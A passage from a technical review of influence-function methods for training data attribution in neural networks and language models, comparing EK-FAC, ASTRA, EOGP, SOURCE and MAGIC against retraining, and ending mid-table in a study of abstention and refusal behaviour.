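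Noise probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch, though, because Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch in their tests to the formula and retraining measuring different things.

### Cosines close to 1

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) traces the outputs of two image-and-text models back to training examples. Its check of EK-FAC looks much more favourable than Hong and colleagues' tables. In cases small enough to write out the target curvature matrix in full, EK-FAC had a cosine fidelity between 0.997 and 0.9996, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

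They chose EK-FAC after trying other methods on the upper part of their models, about 600 million parameters. The exact Hessian had many negative eigenvalues, so the conjugate-gradient solver, which needs positive ones, kept stopping early. The largest influence score rose from 0.19 after 10 iterations to 3.31 after 160, and the two runs shared none of their top ten training examples. Switching to $G$ removed the negative eigenvalues, but the solver still failed to reduce its error reliably, even with strong damping. They therefore had no converged solution at this scale to compare EK-FAC against.

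The empirical Fisher looked better by the usual checks, but multiplying by its inverse hardly changed the query gradient. Yao and colleagues used gradients from 32 examples and solved the damped system almost exactly. Rankings from separate sets of examples had a correlation of 0.993, and the cosine between the solution and the original query gradient was 0.987. The 32 gradients covered so few directions that damping determined nearly everything else. The rankings were therefore close to those of a plain dot product, which is why they were stable.

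This failure also shows why a high cosine can be weak evidence that a curvature approximation is accurate. If $\lambda$ is much larger than the eigenvalues, any two approximations will nearly agree.

In the earlier four-weight example, K-FAC assigned curvature to two directions that are really flat. For a gradient with equal components along the four directions, the cosine between K-FAC's damped iHVP and the exact one is 0.66 at $\lambda = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 10$ it is 0.998, although K-FAC's eigenvalues are just as wrong. Even the raw gradient has a cosine of 0.996 with the exact iHVP at that damping. Yao and colleagues give no damping value with their EK-FAC figures, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the curvature rather than the damping.

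Even without damping, an approximate iHVP can have a high cosine with the exact one and still have a large error under Hong and colleagues' measure. Suppose the true curvatures are 1 and 0.01, an approximation estimates them as 1 and 0.001, and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. The exact iHVP is $(1, 100)$ and the approximate one is $(1, 1000)$. Both point almost entirely along the second axis, so their cosine is 0.99996. But multiplying the approximate iHVP by the true curvature gives $(1, 10)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, which is an error of 40.5.

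The two sets of results also measure different things. Hong and colleagues report each step's share of the gap between the Hessian and K-FAC, and a step can account for a large share even when the gap is small. Their comparison starts from the full Hessian, so it includes the error from replacing $H$ with $G$ and from dropping the links between layers. Comparing EK-FAC with a layer's own block would leave out both errors.

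A cosine near 1 between the approximate and exact iHVPs doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking. At a cosine of 0.997, the component of the approximate iHVP perpendicular to the exact one is still about 8% as long as the whole vector. An influence score is the dot product of the iHVP with a training gradient, and the two vectors can be nearly perpendicular. In Yao and colleagues' models, the gradients of different examples had an average cosine of −0.002. If a training gradient has a cosine of 0.01 with the exact iHVP, a cosine of −0.13 with that perpendicular component is enough to reduce the score to zero.

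## Reusing the EK-FAC eigenbasis for exact solves and compressed gradients

More computation can't remove EK-FAC's bias. An iterative solver such as LiSSA can reduce its error by taking more steps, but it can need thousands of them for each query. Wang and colleagues combine the two in ASTRA, which takes Neumann-series steps and uses EK-FAC to rescale them.

### The update rule

Let $v$ be the query gradient. The damped iHVP is the vector $x$ that minimises

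$$\tfrac12 x^\top (G + \lambda I)\,x - x^\top v.$$

The gradient of this function is $(G + \lambda I)x - v$. A plain Neumann step moves $x$ against that gradient, with the same step size $\alpha$ in every direction. ASTRA first multiplies the gradient by the damped inverse of the EK-FAC matrix, $P$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,(P + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k + \lambda I)\,x_k - v\big].$$

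Here $\tilde G_k$ is an estimate of $G$ from a fresh batch, and $\tilde\lambda$ is the damping for $P$. In numerical work, $P$ is called a preconditioner.

With $x_0 = 0$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\tilde\lambda = \lambda$, the first step gives

$$x_1 = (P + \lambda I)^{-1} v,$$

which is the ordinary EK-FAC answer. Wang and colleagues therefore start from this vector, and all further steps are corrections to EK-FAC.

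With exact $G$, the steps stop changing $x$ only when the bracket is zero, which means $x$ solves the damped system. $P$ doesn't appear in that condition, so errors in EK-FAC affect the speed of convergence but not the solution. With random batches, $x$ fluctuates around the solution, and a shrinking step size reduces the fluctuation. ASTRA still uses $G$ instead of the Hessian, so it can't remove the error from that replacement.

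EK-FAC replaces the earlier two-by-two block, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere, with the identity. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this gives $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$ a self-influence of 0.91 instead of 9.1. ASTRA with $\alpha = 1$ corrects this error gradually, reaching 5.9 after ten steps and 9.0 after fifty.

In this example the preconditioner is a multiple of the identity, so it doesn't speed up convergence. It helps when curvatures differ widely. Suppose they range from 0.01 to 100 and $\lambda = 0.01$. Without preconditioning, the steepest direction limits the step size to about 0.01, and reducing the error in the flattest direction to 1% of its initial value takes about 23,000 steps. If EK-FAC estimates the damped curvature to within a factor of two in every direction, ASTRA with $\alpha = 0.5$ takes at most 16 steps to achieve the same reduction.

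### Results against retraining

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC in seven settings. For each, they drew 100 random halves of the training data, retrained on every half with several random seeds, and measured the LDS on 100 queries (103 for the concrete task).

| Data | Network | Training examples | Retrained models | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | MLP | 896 | 10,000 | 0.0017 |
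| Parkinson's measurements | MLP | 5,280 | 10,000 | 0.00091 |
| MNIST | MLP | 6,144 | 5,000 | 0.0052 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MLP | 6,144 | 5,000 | 0.0052 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30% random labels | MLP, three epochs | 6,144 | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 3,072 | 5,000 | 0.014 |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,656 | 1,000 | 0.011 |

Both methods used the same $\lambda$, which came from SOURCE (see the next section). ASTRA had the higher LDS in almost every setting. Its LDS was about 0.5 in many settings with a single model, and ensembling (averaging scores across models trained with different seeds) often raised it to about 0.6.

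The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where ensembled ASTRA reached about 0.6 and EK-FAC 0.25. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutions that ASTRA doesn't depend on once it has converged.

The gain on Fashion-MNIST was small for a single model and became large only with ensembling. Wang and colleagues suggest that the iHVP is the main limit on accuracy in some settings, while in others the main limit is an assumption, such as the existence of a single best set of weights. Ensembling reduces the harm from that assumption, so in those settings an accurate iHVP shows its full benefit only with ensembling.

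A simple example shows why the two improvements reinforce each other. Suppose the true effects have a variance of 1 and each score contains two independent errors, each with a variance of 1. One error comes from EK-FAC's bias and is the same for every seed, while the other differs between seeds. A single model's scores have a correlation of 0.58 with the true effects, and averaging ten models raises it to 0.69. Without the bias, the same averaging raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.95.

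Some of these results may have come from partial solves, judging by the published settings. On MNIST, ASTRA ran for 200 steps with $\alpha = 0.1\lambda$, halved the step size every 50 steps, and used momentum of 0.9, which makes steps about ten times as effective. If these numbers apply to the update as written above, the run would remove over 99% of the error where EK-FAC understates the damped curvature tenfold, but only 5% where EK-FAC overstates it tenfold. The GPT-2 run used larger steps and would remove about 95% even in the second case. A fuller solve on the small networks might therefore change their LDS further.

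In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the speed of ASTRA and the plain Neumann series on four of the datasets, using one query per dataset and the best of six step sizes for each solver. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, while the plain series made slow progress. ASTRA's best step size was 0.01 on all four datasets. The plain series' best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1, and its LDS was very sensitive to that choice.

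The extra computation is modest for a search over a large dataset. On GPT-2, 300 steps with batches of 16 sequences process 4,800 sequences, about as many as the whole fine-tuning set. Each product with $G$ takes about as much computation as one or two gradients. In a search of 10 million sequences, the solve would increase total computation by less than 0.1% for one query, or by up to about 10% for 100 queries that share the training gradients. These estimates assume that a larger model needs neither more steps nor larger batches, but GPT-2 was the largest model Wang and colleagues tested.

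### Stopping early adds damping

To see how much damping an early stop adds, suppose the plain series uses exact $G$, starts from zero and runs for $J$ steps:

$$x_J = \alpha \sum_{j=0}^{J-1} \big(I - \alpha(G + \lambda I)\big)^j v.$$

Along an eigenvector with curvature $\sigma$, this is an ordinary geometric series. Its sum multiplies the gradient's component by

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha(\sigma + \lambda))^J}{\sigma + \lambda} \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha J(\sigma + \lambda)}}{\sigma + \lambda}.$$

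If $\alpha J(\sigma + \lambda)$ is large, the exponential vanishes and the weight is the correct one, $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$. If it is small, the weight is close to $\alpha J$, whatever the curvature. A simpler expression has the same two limits:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma + \lambda + \frac{1}{\alpha J}}.$$

Between the limits, the exponential formula exceeds the simpler one by at most 30%. Stopping after $J$ steps therefore has roughly the same effect as increasing the damping from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + 1/(\alpha J)$. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.01$, the added damping falls to 0.0001 only after a million steps.

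Preconditioning largely avoids this. If $P$ equaled $G$, ASTRA started from zero would have weight $(1 - (1 - \alpha)^J)/(\sigma + \lambda)$ after $J$ steps. Every direction would fall short by the same factor, which doesn't affect the ranking. In practice, early stopping distorts ASTRA's scores only where EK-FAC's curvature estimate is wrong.

### What happens without the flat directions

Added damping matters only if the flat directions contain useful information. Wang and colleagues tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They grouped the EK-FAC eigenvectors into five nested sets, with eigenvalues above 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. As each solver ran, they projected its current iHVP estimate onto each set and measured the LDS of the scores computed from that projection.

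Keeping only the high-curvature directions clearly lowered the LDS. With the plain series, those directions converged early, and the LDS kept rising as the solver made progress in the flatter ones. This delay was much smaller with ASTRA.

The result is a reason for caution about methods that save space by keeping only the directions with the largest eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues name two methods that may do this: LoGra, which projects gradients with a separate small matrix for each side of a layer, and a method that approximates the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian by Arnoldi iteration.

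However, the experiment used $\lambda = 0.0001$, chosen to make the effect of low curvature visible. At this value, a direction with curvature 0.001 counts 91 times as much as one with curvature 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.0052$, the value used in the main MNIST comparison, it counts 17 times as much. Dropping flat directions should therefore do less harm under ordinary damping, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much less.

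### Storing one bit per coordinate

The EK-FAC eigenbasis can also help to compress training gradients for storage. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, from September 2026, uses it in this way. Its method, EOGP, treats each weight matrix separately and has three steps:

1. Rotate the training gradient into the Kronecker eigenbasis and keep the $m$ coordinates with the largest measured eigenvalues. Divide each by $\sqrt{\Lambda_i + \lambda}$, where $\Lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue.
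2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to a sample of these shortened gradients, and keep the $k$ directions in which they have the largest mean square.
3. Store only the sign of each of the $k$ coordinates, plus their mean absolute value as a common scale.

A query gradient goes through the first two steps but keeps its full precision. The query and training gradients are each divided by $\sqrt{\Lambda_i + \lambda}$, which is called half-whitening, so their dot product contains the factor $1/(\Lambda_i + \lambda)$ required for an influence score.

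Suppose a training gradient has the final coordinates $(3, -1, 2, -2)$. EOGP stores the signs $(+, -, +, -)$ and the scale 2, which represent $(2, -2, 2, -2)$. With a query of $(2, -1, 1, 0)$, the stored version gives a score of 8 instead of 9.

After half-whitening with the exact damped curvature, an influence score is a plain dot product. If the query can be any unit vector, the worst possible error for a training example is the length of the part that compression removes. PCA minimises the average square of that length among all linear projections to $k$ coordinates. Full PCA would take too much computation for a large model, so EOGP first uses EK-FAC to narrow the choice of directions. The PCA step can then combine these directions, which partly makes up for the correlations that EK-FAC ignores.

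For OLMo 2, a family of open language models, the experiments used $m = 262{,}144$ and fitted the PCA on 10,000 conversations. With $k = 2{,}048$, a training example for the 32-billion-parameter model takes up 116 kilobytes instead of 62 gigabytes, about 540,000 times less.

However, the matrices for the PCA step take up another 481 gigabytes, as much as the compressed gradients of about 4 million examples, so the savings are greatest for very large datasets. A variant called EOGP-R replaces PCA with a random projection that needs no stored matrices. Compressing one example with EOGP takes about a quarter of a second on one Nvidia B200 GPU, or about 29 days for 10 million examples.

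### How much accuracy survives

On GPT-2, the researchers compared EOGP's predictions with the results of retraining. An uncompressed gradient takes up 162 megabytes. At 384 kilobytes per example, EOGP's LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC. At 96 kilobytes, its LDS was higher than that of every competing compression method at 1,536 kilobytes. Retraining without the examples that EOGP ranked highest also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than retraining without those chosen by the competing methods.

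On GPT-2, reducing each coordinate to one bit changed EOGP scores little, with median correlations of 0.89 to 0.92 between the one-bit and 16-bit scores. For LoGra with random projections, the same correlation fell to 0.09 at the largest size tested. One possible explanation is that half-whitening makes the coordinates more similar in size, so a single scale represents them better.

Retraining the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, would take too much computation, so the researchers instead measured how well the compressed scores reproduced EK-FAC's ranking of 1,000 training examples. EOGP stored less than 16 kilobytes per example and was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage.

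To justify this measure, they returned to GPT-2 and compared 28 configurations. Those that agreed more with EK-FAC usually had a higher LDS, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for agreement on the top 20 examples and 0.84 for agreement on the whole ranking. But a method can't score higher on this measure by being more accurate than EK-FAC. A converged ASTRA solution, for example, would score lower wherever it corrected EK-FAC's errors.

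In principle, the two methods can work together. One could solve for a query's iHVP with ASTRA, rotate it into the Kronecker eigenbasis, multiply each coordinate by $\sqrt{\Lambda_i + \lambda}$, and compare the result with the stored training gradients. The square roots cancel, so the only errors would come from dropping coordinates and storing signs. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Do the two results conflict?

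EOGP's first step keeps the directions of highest curvature, a choice that lowered the LDS in ASTRA's projection experiment. The two findings are compatible, mainly because the two papers use different damping. EOGP sets $\lambda$ to a tenth of each matrix's mean eigenvalue, the rule from the 2023 language-model study.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, explain how damping affects compression. Without damping, a projection preserves every score between gradients in the range of the curvature matrix only if it has at least as many coordinates as the matrix has non-zero eigenvalues. With damping, the number of coordinates needed for a given accuracy grows with the effective dimension,

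$$d_\lambda = \sum_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_k + \lambda}.$$

A direction adds almost 1 to this sum if its curvature is far above $\lambda$, and almost nothing if it is far below. Suppose a layer has a million directions, 1% with an eigenvalue of 100 and the rest with 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.1$, about a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, the effective dimension is about 100,000. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, it is about 990,000, so almost no directions can be discarded.

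The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate rankings, though. Its error bound is relative to the two gradients' undamped self-influences, which can be far larger than the damped score between them. It also covers random projections, not the selection of particular eigenvectors. Finally, it bounds the error in approximating the damped score, whereas Wang and colleagues measured the effect of retraining. A compressed score can closely match a heavily damped one that predicts retraining poorly.

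The GPT-2 results for EOGP do include retraining, and they suggest that compression lowers the LDS. At 384 kilobytes, EOGP keeps about 3 million coordinates for roughly 81 million weights. Its LDS comes close to K-FAC's but doesn't reach it, and uncompressed EK-FAC scores higher than both. The lower LDS could come from discarding the flat directions, from the PCA step or from the one-bit storage. Repeating ASTRA's projection experiment with EOGP's damping rule would help separate these causes.

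Rare facts are most at risk, as they are with a thresholded pseudo-inverse. PCA limits the error for the worst possible query, but that error is averaged over training examples. Suppose a fact appears in 10 of 10 million training sequences, and each of the ten has a half-whitened component of 5 along some direction. The mean square along that direction is 0.000025, compared with about 0.9 for a direction of average curvature. PCA would probably discard it, even though it could provide most of the score for a query about that fact. A random sample of 10,000 sequences has only a 1% chance of containing any of the ten.

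## Predicting retraining and finding the relevant data

An EK-FAC score can be wrong because the curvature estimate is inaccurate. Even with accurate curvature, it can be wrong because the influence formula describes a small change around the final weights, while people usually want to know how the model would have turned out if it had trained on different data.

ASTRA improves the curvature estimate without changing the formula. Another method, SOURCE, changes the formula but still uses EK-FAC to estimate the curvature.

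### Following the training run

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive SOURCE from the steps of stochastic gradient descent. (Bae also led the 2022 work that introduced the PBRF.) Suppose we give example $z_m$ the weight $1 + \epsilon$ whenever it appears in a batch. Let $\eta_k$ be the learning rate at step $k$, $B$ the batch size, $g_k$ the example's gradient and $\delta_k$ the number of times it appears in that batch. The extra weight shifts the parameters by $-\eta_k \delta_k g_k/B$ per unit of $\epsilon$. Every later step $j$ multiplies this shift by $I - \eta_j H_j$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian of that step's batch, because training pulls the weights back along curved directions. After $T$ steps the total is

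$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{k} \frac{\eta_k\,\delta_k}{B}\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k.$$

Computing this sum exactly is called unrolling. It doesn't require training to converge, but it needs the weights from every step. In 2024, the largest model for which Bae and colleagues knew of an exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters.

SOURCE divides the run into a few segments. Within each segment, it treats the average Hessian, the example's average gradient and the learning rate as constant, and it ignores correlations between steps. For a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the sum then becomes a geometric series. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the gradient gets the weight

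$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma},$$

and each later segment multiplies the result by its own $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$.

The weight for one segment matches the earlier one for gradient descent in continuous time, with $t = \eta K$. An influence function with damping $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$ is therefore roughly single-segment SOURCE, and the length of training determines $\lambda$.

Influence functions lack the factor for later segments. Suppose an example appears only in the first of two segments, each with $\eta K = 10$. The second segment leaves 0.005% of the example's effect along a direction with curvature 1, and 90% along a direction with curvature 0.01. An influence function computed at the final weights would give the example the same score whether it appeared only in the first segment or only in the second.

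EK-FAC suits this method because one can apply the exponentials directly to its eigenvalues, and because those eigenvalues can't be negative. A negative eigenvalue would make $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$ grow with the length of training, and the scores could explode.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints grouped into three segments and fitted EK-FAC at every checkpoint. This takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. A variant that first averages the weights within each segment reduces the factor to three.

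### What SOURCE gained over a single checkpoint

The experiments covered regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, with models of up to 120 million parameters. For each task, Bae and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of the training data and retrained on each subset between 5 and 100 times. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than EK-FAC influence functions and the other methods they tested. Averaging scores over ten runs improved both SOURCE and EK-FAC influence functions, and SOURCE still had the highest LDS except on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9. ASTRA's results suggest that this exception arose because SOURCE uses EK-FAC's curvature, which was especially poor for that network.

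The advantage was larger when influence functions' assumptions failed. In one test, Bae and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels and stopped training after three epochs. EK-FAC influence functions did worse in this test than TracIn, which sums dot products of gradients from several checkpoints and uses no curvature. Influence functions had done better than TracIn on networks trained close to convergence. SOURCE did best in both cases.

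In another test, Bae and colleagues trained a network on one dataset and then on a second, for example on digits rotated by different angles, and tried to trace the final model's behaviour back to the first dataset. Influence functions can't separate the two stages, so the datasets had to be pooled to apply them. SOURCE used one segment per stage, and its scores from a single run were usually better than the other methods' averages over ten runs.

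They also removed the training examples with the highest scores for each of 100 correctly classified test examples and retrained. Removing the examples SOURCE scored highest caused more misclassifications than removing those the other methods scored highest, including on CIFAR-10. This test matters in practice because it depends on the highest-scoring examples, whereas the LDS depends on scores across the whole training set.

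Both methods take their curvature from EK-FAC, so most of SOURCE's advantage probably comes from its formula. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because SOURCE also averages gradients and curvature over several checkpoints, which may remove some noise, and weights the flat directions differently.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, handle two training stages without segments. They assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta - \theta^{\text{pt}}\|^2$ for moving away from the pretrained weights $\theta^{\text{pt}}$. The score for a pretraining example then uses two inverse curvature matrices, one for each stage:

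$$\nabla f(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top (H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^{\text{pt}}).$$

EK-FAC approximates both. Under this assumption, fine-tuning preserves a fraction $\alpha/(\sigma + \alpha)$ of a shift in the pretrained weights. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it preserves 9% of the shift along a direction with curvature 1 and 91% along one with curvature 0.01. SOURCE's exponential gives nearly the same fraction in the low-curvature direction but a far smaller one in the high-curvature direction.

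Bao and colleagues report that this score traced facts to pretraining data better than the ordinary influence function. They also found that the transformer's MLP weights contributed proportionally more to the estimates than its attention weights. This gives some support to scoring only MLP layers, but the comparison measures contributions to the score, not how well the score predicts retraining.

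### The gap to exact differentiation

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods in the same setting. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, chose 50 test sequences as queries, and retrained the model 400 times on subsets of the data.

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
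| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. MAGIC repeats the training run, saves enough intermediate states to reconstruct every step, and backpropagates the query's loss through the whole run. TrackStar is an influence function that compresses the gradients and uses their second moments in place of the curvature. In this comparison, it compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 1,024 numbers, while EK-FAC used full gradients.

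These numbers translate into how often each method's scores correctly predict which of two models, trained on different random subsets, has the lower loss on a query. If scores and losses are roughly normally distributed, EK-FAC is right about 59% of the time, SOURCE 63%, and MAGIC 94%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Like EK-FAC, MAGIC computes a first-order effect for each example and adds the effects up. Its sums predict the retrained models almost perfectly, so neither the adding up nor random variation between retraining runs can explain much of the gap between EK-FAC's low LDS and MAGIC's.

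But the gap doesn't measure how accurate the Kronecker factors are, because EK-FAC influence functions also use only the final weights, replace the Hessian with $G$, add damping and ignore the optimizer, which here was Adam. Solving the damped system exactly would not remove any of these differences.

SOURCE closes about 18% of the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC. The other 82% comes from both curvature errors and the remaining errors in SOURCE's formula, such as treating the gradients as constant within a segment. ASTRA's higher LDS in most of its own experiments suggests that curvature errors account for part of the 82%. Running ASTRA to convergence on these 400 models would show how much.

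MAGIC can also work on larger models if one fine-tunes only a LoRA adapter. Quirke and colleagues used it with a 7-billion-parameter model and 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity-related text. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when random tokens were removed.

### Training with and without the target data

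A researcher who wants to find the source of a behaviour may only need the top-ranked examples to include the relevant ones, even if the scores don't predict the loss of a retrained model. This is hard to test because it requires knowing which examples are relevant.

*Under the Influence* addresses this by controlling the training data. The researchers removed every sentence they could find with a target property, such as a particular grammatical construction. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. Then they kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since those are where the removed sentences probably taught the model something.

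The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the targets were grammatical: which quantifiers can follow "there are", agreement in reflexives such as "himself", word order in certain questions, and words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. Each query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, so that influence on the words the pair shared would largely cancel.

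The other target was factual knowledge, such as which city is the capital of Poland. For each fact, the filter removed sentences that mentioned both entities, or only one if that entity was rare enough. The models trained on either Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, or Wikipedia.

The table shows results for the largest models. Precision is the share of the best attribution method's ten top-ranked sentences that had the target property. The search covered about 5 million sentences for grammar and for the Common Corpus facts.

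| Target | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC had the highest precision for all four grammatical targets. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity, which uses no curvature, was the weakest of the three throughout.

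BM25, a text-search formula that compares words, found relevant sentences for reflexives with 100% precision and tied with the best attribution method for question word order. It did worse on the other targets. Reflexives are easy to find by matching words, because the two sentences in a reflexive pair can differ only in a word such as "himself".

The scores can be right even when precision is low. For a query about "himself", the method might rank a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" highly. That sentence has no reflexive, but it could help the model learn which pronouns go with "boy". Most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the target construction had a related feature like this.

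The problem is greater for facts, because filtering reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points. The full model had learned only 261 Wikipedia facts and 52 Common Corpus facts that the filtered model hadn't. The models must have had other ways to get many of the answers right. Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia facts, 19% mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned only one. A model may well learn which answers are common from sentences that mention only one entity, so counting all of them as errors would understate the method's accuracy.

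### Why the eigenvalue correction made little difference

The main experiments used plain K-FAC. *Under the Influence* also compares it with EK-FAC on the grammatical targets, using the largest model and 500,000 sentences for each target. These are the precisions with the usual damping:

| Method | Reflexives | "There are" | Question order | Negation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, curvature before compression | 37.3% | 90.0% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 56.1% |
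| K-FAC, curvature before compression | 37.6% | 88.8% | 48.1% | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| K-FAC, both in one step | 33.6% | 86.5% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 54.1% |

The correction raised the mean by 0.2 points, and by 0.4 points with a tenth of the damping. Applying the curvature and the random projection in one step lowered K-FAC's score by about two points. The main experiments used this faster version, which has to damp the two factors separately. As with optimizers, this separation adds unwanted terms to the damping.

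Three features of the experiment make it a weak test of the correction. First, the researchers multiplied every gradient by the square root of the inverse curvature and then divided it by its length. The squared length before this division is the example's self-influence, and correcting self-influence is one of the main benefits of EK-FAC. In the earlier four-weight layer, a unit gradient along a flat direction had a self-influence of 10 under EK-FAC and 2.94 under K-FAC. After normalisation, both become 1. The correction can still change how much each direction counts in a gradient that combines several, but it no longer affects the gradient's length.

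Compression also affects the scores. The researchers compared different versions on 16 query pairs per target. EK-FAC and K-FAC scores had rank correlations of at least 0.97 when both used the same form of compression. But when the researchers compressed only the query gradients, to rank 32, the correlations with the projected versions were between 0.20 and 0.75. The choice of compression therefore changed the scores far more than the eigenvalues did. Precision varied by at most six points on these queries, so versions can have similar precision even when their scores differ greatly.

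The experiment used a single random seed for each amount of training data. For the negation target, the accuracies in the table imply that between 32 and 46 of the 100 query pairs met the selection condition. With ten sentences per query, the 0.3-point difference between EK-FAC and K-FAC corresponds to about one sentence, so a different seed could easily reverse it.

The correction helped more in studies that used full gradients and measured the effects of retraining. It raised the LDS in Hong and colleagues' small networks and in the GPT-2 experiments on one-bit storage. The grammar experiments measured something else, so these results don't contradict them. Plain K-FAC may be good enough for a search with compressed and normalised gradients, but the correction's extra pass over the data seems worthwhile for predicting the effect of removing data.

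### Facts, misalignment and wrong labels

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to *Under the Influence*, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Without retraining, we can't tell whether EK-FAC missed influential documents or the models had learned those facts mainly from other text. The controlled experiments on facts suggest both are possible.

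Jaburi and colleagues (2025) did retrain, in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*. They found, as Quirke and colleagues report, that filtering the fine-tuning data by attribution scores did at least as well as a harmful-data classifier. But *Under the Influence* notes that plain gradient similarity often matched EK-FAC in this work.

This makes sense if the harmful examples form a distinct group, because their gradients may then differ enough from the rest for any reasonable similarity measure to separate them. Curvature should matter more for ranking examples within a group, or for comparing examples whose gradients lie mostly in steep directions with those whose gradients lie mostly in flat ones. Jaburi and colleagues' result is good evidence that attribution can guide data filtering, but weak evidence that the filtering needs EK-FAC.

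Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review LiSSA and EK-FAC and evaluate influence functions for attribution and for finding mislabelled training data. They argue that EK-FAC's approximation error is significantly smaller than LiSSA's for large models. Their argument assumes that $G$ and its EK-FAC approximation have the same eigenvectors, $Q$. The error in the damped iHVP for a vector $v$ is then at most

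$$\big\|(\Lambda_{\text{true}} + \lambda I)^{-1} - (\Lambda_{\text{EK}} + \lambda I)^{-1}\big\| \cdot \|v\|,$$

where the two diagonal matrices hold the true and the estimated eigenvalues.

The bound is correct, but its assumption excludes the error we most need to know about. If EK-FAC's directions were the true eigenvectors, its measured eigenvalues would be exact apart from sampling error, and the bound would be zero. The bound doesn't account for errors in the directions or for the interactions between layers that EK-FAC ignores. Whether EK-FAC or LiSSA is more accurate also depends on how long LiSSA runs.

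Detecting wrong labels is also an indirect test of an influence score. Bae and colleagues warn that it is often unclear how such tasks relate to predicting the effect of retraining. For instance, a mislabeled example tends to have a large gradient, so even a method with a poor curvature approximation could detect it.

### Reweighting and rewriting the selected examples

An influence score predicts the effect of giving a training example more or less weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on four open-weight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning examples by their influence on the log-probability of suitable responses to 300 such questions.

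They then took equal numbers of examples from the top and bottom of the ranking. The top examples, called helpful, should encourage abstention, and the bottom examples, called harmful, should discourage it. In most experiments, they changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data at a time, and they kept the data order fixed when retraining.

The predictions mostly failed. Doubling the weight of the selected examples or deleting them had small and unstable effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. But when Luo and colleagues kept the instructions and replaced the responses, abstention changed strongly, increasing when the new responses declined to answer and decreasing when they gave an answer. These effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples.

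They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The table shows scores on a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, where higher scores mean safer behaviour. The unmodified model scored 0.792.

| Change | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
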